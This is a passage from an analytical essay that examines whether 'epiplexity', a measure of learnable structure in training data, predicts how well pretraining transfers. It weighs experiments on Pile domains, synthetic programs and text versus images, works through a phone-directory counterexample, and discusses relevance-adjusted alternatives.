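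This is good evidence that reuse happens, but it doesn't show that reuse grows with epiplexity. A dataset of random strings, each written twice, has very low epiplexity, because the first copy is noise and a short copying routine predicts the second. Yet a model trained on it learns more or less exactly what an induction head does. Brackets are also simple to describe. The best-understood reusable parts therefore come from data with little structure, and a trainer could supply them in a brief warm-up. For reuse to grow with epiplexity, rich data would need to add other reusable parts, and there is much less evidence of this from inside models.

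Gu and colleagues found a pattern suggesting that the kind of structure matters. Their Blocksworld programs helped with text and code as much as programs optimized for text and code did. They also tried programs optimized for three other puzzles. The programs for Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, did equally well. The programs for a sliding-tile puzzle and for Countdown, an arithmetic game, were 0.18 and 0.20 points of perplexity worse, though chance could explain either gap. Puzzle-specific material made up 3% and 12% of the data from the two better programs, and about 23% for each of the other two. Four programs are too few to establish a rule, and nobody examined which parts of the networks were reused.

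### Five domains from the Pile

Su and colleagues ran the most direct test of the link between epiplexity and transfer. They trained five models with 124 million parameters, each on 15 billion tokens from one domain of the Pile: arXiv papers, GitHub code, PubMed papers, Wikipedia, or the web pages of PileCC. They then compared each domain's prequential estimate with its model's average accuracy on seven tests, without further training.

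The correlation was 0.88, with a p-value of 0.05. For comparison, the correlation between accuracy and the weight norm, a measure of the overall size of a model's parameters, was 0.01. The paper calls the result "suggestive rather than conclusive".

With only five points, the correlations are imprecise. The usual 95% interval for a correlation of 0.88 runs from about −0.01 to 0.99. The interval for the weight norm's correlation runs from about −0.88 to 0.88, so the experiment can't rule out that the weight norm predicts accuracy just as well. The rank correlation for epiplexity was 0.90, so the two rankings agreed except for one pair of neighbours. Of the 120 possible orders, five agree at least this well, so a random order would do so about 4% of the time.

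More domains would narrow these intervals but wouldn't remove the main confound, which is how similar each domain is to the tests. The tests cover everyday stories and school science, which suits web pages. PileCC came first on both epiplexity and accuracy, and arXiv and GitHub came last on both. Ranking the domains by similarity to the tests would probably also put web pages at the top and mathematical papers and code at the bottom. Comparing epiplexity with the weight norm doesn't separate these explanations, because the weight norm doesn't measure similarity either.

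A better experiment would record each model's loss on the text of the test questions and check whether epiplexity still predicts accuracy after controlling for that loss. It would also include tests that suit the low-scoring domains, such as programming for GitHub, and some that resemble none of the five domains, such as Sokoban. If the reuse argument is right, PileCC should keep its lead over GitHub on Sokoban.

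The Wikipedia estimate, one of only five, may also be unreliable. Su and colleagues meant to use only domains large enough for a single pass, but Leo Gao and colleagues (2020), who introduced the Pile, list only about 6.4 gibibytes of distinct Wikipedia text. At four bytes per token, that is less than 2 billion tokens. Unless the experiment used a larger copy, the Wikipedia model trained on the same articles about nine times, and any memorization would have distorted its estimate.

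The similarity problem affects two other results less. The chess experiment held the content fixed, although it offers only one pair to compare. Gu and colleagues, who had no part in proposing epiplexity, found a rank correlation of −0.64 between epiplexity and later perplexity. Their programs print only abstract symbols, so no program could do well because its output covered the same subjects as an encyclopedia. This result deserves more weight than the one from the five domains, even though the networks were tiny.

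### Why text transfers more widely than images

In the scaling-law estimates, text has about 18 times the epiplexity of images. Finzi and colleagues use this gap to help explain why text pretraining has proved useful for robot control, theorem proving and forecasting, while image pretraining has not spread in the same way.

Tokenization explains some of the gap but probably not all of it. Replacing pixels with learned codes cuts the factor from 18 to about 6.5 without changing what the images show. But text still ranked first in the smaller experiment, where each token was a single character or greyscale pixel.

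The choice of images may matter more. That experiment used CIFAR-5M, a set of images sampled from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten categories, such as frogs and trucks. Web text, by contrast, covers almost every subject people write about. A broad collection of photographs might narrow or even close the gap.

The same measurements rank chess games above images, so the explanation also implies that a model trained on chess should transfer more widely than one trained on images. Nobody has tested this, but it seems unlikely, given how often researchers start from pretrained image networks for work on medical scans or satellite pictures.

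The choice of tasks is another plausible explanation. Language models could attempt all three tasks because each was expressed in text. In the robot study that Finzi and colleagues cite, the model chose among actions described in words. The forecasting study wrote its numbers out as digits, and formal proofs are already text. If the tasks had been outlining tumours, judging distances and spotting cracks in metal, image pretraining would have looked general-purpose instead.

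A fairer comparison would train the same architecture separately on equal amounts of varied text and varied images, then test both models on data that is neither, such as raw sensor readings. Until somebody does this, we can treat the gap in epiplexity as at most one of several possible reasons why text transfers so well.

### A million phone numbers

The phone directory mentioned earlier shows that data can have a lot of structure and still be of little use. Suppose a dataset contains a million names, each with a random ten-digit phone number. Each example is a randomly drawn name followed by its number, and each name appears about 20 times. A number has 10¹⁰ possible values, so specifying one takes log₂ 10¹⁰, or about 33.2 bits. The table leaves out the names, which take the same number of bits either way.

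| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the numbers | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treats every digit as random | very few | 664 million | 664 million |
| Stores the directory | 33.2 million | 0 | 33.2 million |

Storing the directory makes the total far shorter, so the dataset has about 33 million bits of learnable structure. If each name had appeared only once, storing its number would have saved nothing, and the same digits would have counted as noise.

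A model that has learned the directory can look up those million people's numbers, but it is no better at arithmetic or grammar and can't predict the entries in another directory. Yet a large enough directory could score as high on structure as ordinary text. The scaling-law estimate puts the structure in a trillion tokens of language at about 9 × 10¹⁰ bits. A directory of 2.7 billion numbers would match that, and at 20 tokens per listing, a trillion tokens could list every number about 18 times.

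As with the biased coin, a program that learns the entries as it goes would have about the same total, with nearly all the bits in the data part. The practical estimators leave out such programs, and they may even exaggerate the problem. If a network needs ten exposures to memorize a number, and each exposure adds the full 33.2 bits, the prequential estimate is 332 million bits.

A good measure should not simply exclude arbitrary associations, because much ordinary knowledge consists of them, such as the capital of Mongolia or the atomic weight of tin. A company that answers phone enquiries would want the phone directory. The directory is poor training data for most purposes because few tasks call for it, and we cannot learn that by measuring the directory alone.

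Finzi and colleagues concede the general point, writing that epiplexity measures the amount of structure "irrespective of its content".

### A test with irrelevant structure

In *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, Li (2026) tried to produce the same kind of failure in a trained network. Each training sequence had 64 tokens. The last six posed a small puzzle about whether two symbols belonged to the same hidden group, and the rest were irrelevant background. Dataset A had a very regular background, but only 10% of its puzzles had a meaningful answer. Dataset B had a less regular background, but 95% of its puzzles had a meaningful answer.

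Li trained a small transformer on each dataset, froze it, and trained a second small network to read the answer from its internal state. The test sequences had altered backgrounds. Dataset A scored higher on Li's measure of structure with all three random seeds, but dataset B led to better accuracy with two of them, by 25 and 47 percentage points. With the third seed, A was ahead by less than a point.

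When Li made the puzzles equally informative in both datasets, A still scored higher on the measure, but the average difference in accuracy almost disappeared. The regular background had raised A's score without helping with the puzzle.

The experiment is weak evidence about epiplexity because Li's measure is essentially the lowest validation loss with its sign reversed, so more predictable data scores higher. A's highly repetitive background might well have had less epiplexity than B's. The experiment mainly confirms that low loss is a poor guide to the value of data. Li's broader argument, that the total amount of structure can differ from the amount relevant to a task, doesn't depend on this measure, and the phone directory example supports it with fewer assumptions.

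### Adding relevance to the measure

One proposed fix is to condition on what a model already knows. *Compositional Objectives* defines conditional epiplexity as the length of the best program for predicting one data object when given another as input. If the input is an existing model, the measure counts only structure that is new to that model. This would keep a trainer from selecting data that teaches what the model has already learned. It wouldn't exclude the phone directory, because a model that has never seen the numbers still has 33 million bits to learn.

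Relevance requires some reference to other tasks. Finzi and colleagues cite a 2025 argument by Alessandro Achille and Stefano Soatto that past data help with a new task by reducing the time needed to solve it, and that the best possible speed-up depends on how much information the data and the task share. A measure in this spirit would compare two code lengths for some target data Y:

saving = MDL_T(Y) − MDL_T(Y | M)

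where M is a model trained on the candidate dataset and MDL_T is the total length of the best two-part code. The saving can't fall much below zero, because a program is free to ignore M. For the phone directory, it would be about zero on almost any target.

Using the total matters here because epiplexity alone can rise even when M helps enormously with Y. Suppose Y is encrypted text and M contains the key. Without the key, Y looks like noise and has almost no epiplexity. The key turns it into readable text with plenty of structure, so its epiplexity goes up.

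A trainer could estimate the saving from two loss curves on Y, one for a new model and one for a model pretrained on the candidate data. In the earlier example with 4,000 tokens of source code, the new model's losses of 6, 4, 3 and 2 bits came to 15,000 bits. If the pretrained model had losses of 4, 3, 2 and 2, its total would be 11,000 bits, a saving of 4,000.

The drawback is that somebody has to choose Y, and epiplexity was attractive because it didn't require a target. Using many different targets would reduce the problem. The trainer could then favour datasets that help with several unrelated targets, on the assumption that such datasets are more likely to help with tasks nobody has thought of.

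EpiSelect could do something similar without outside targets. It currently credits a domain for what the model learns from it about that domain and about the others. If a trainer added the phone directory as another source, EpiSelect would keep crediting it until the model had memorized the numbers. Counting only the effects on other domains would remove that credit. In the earlier example with code and mathematics, this change would lower the score for code from 0.36 to 0.06 and the score for mathematics from 0.24 to zero.

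That result also shows a drawback of the change. Mathematics would get no credit, simply because the only other domain in the example was code and the model learned nothing about code from mathematics. The method would also depend entirely on the estimated effects between domains, which are the hardest part of EpiSelect to measure. A trainer would probably do better to keep some credit for what a domain teaches about itself, and to check the highest-scoring sources by testing small models on a few unrelated tasks.
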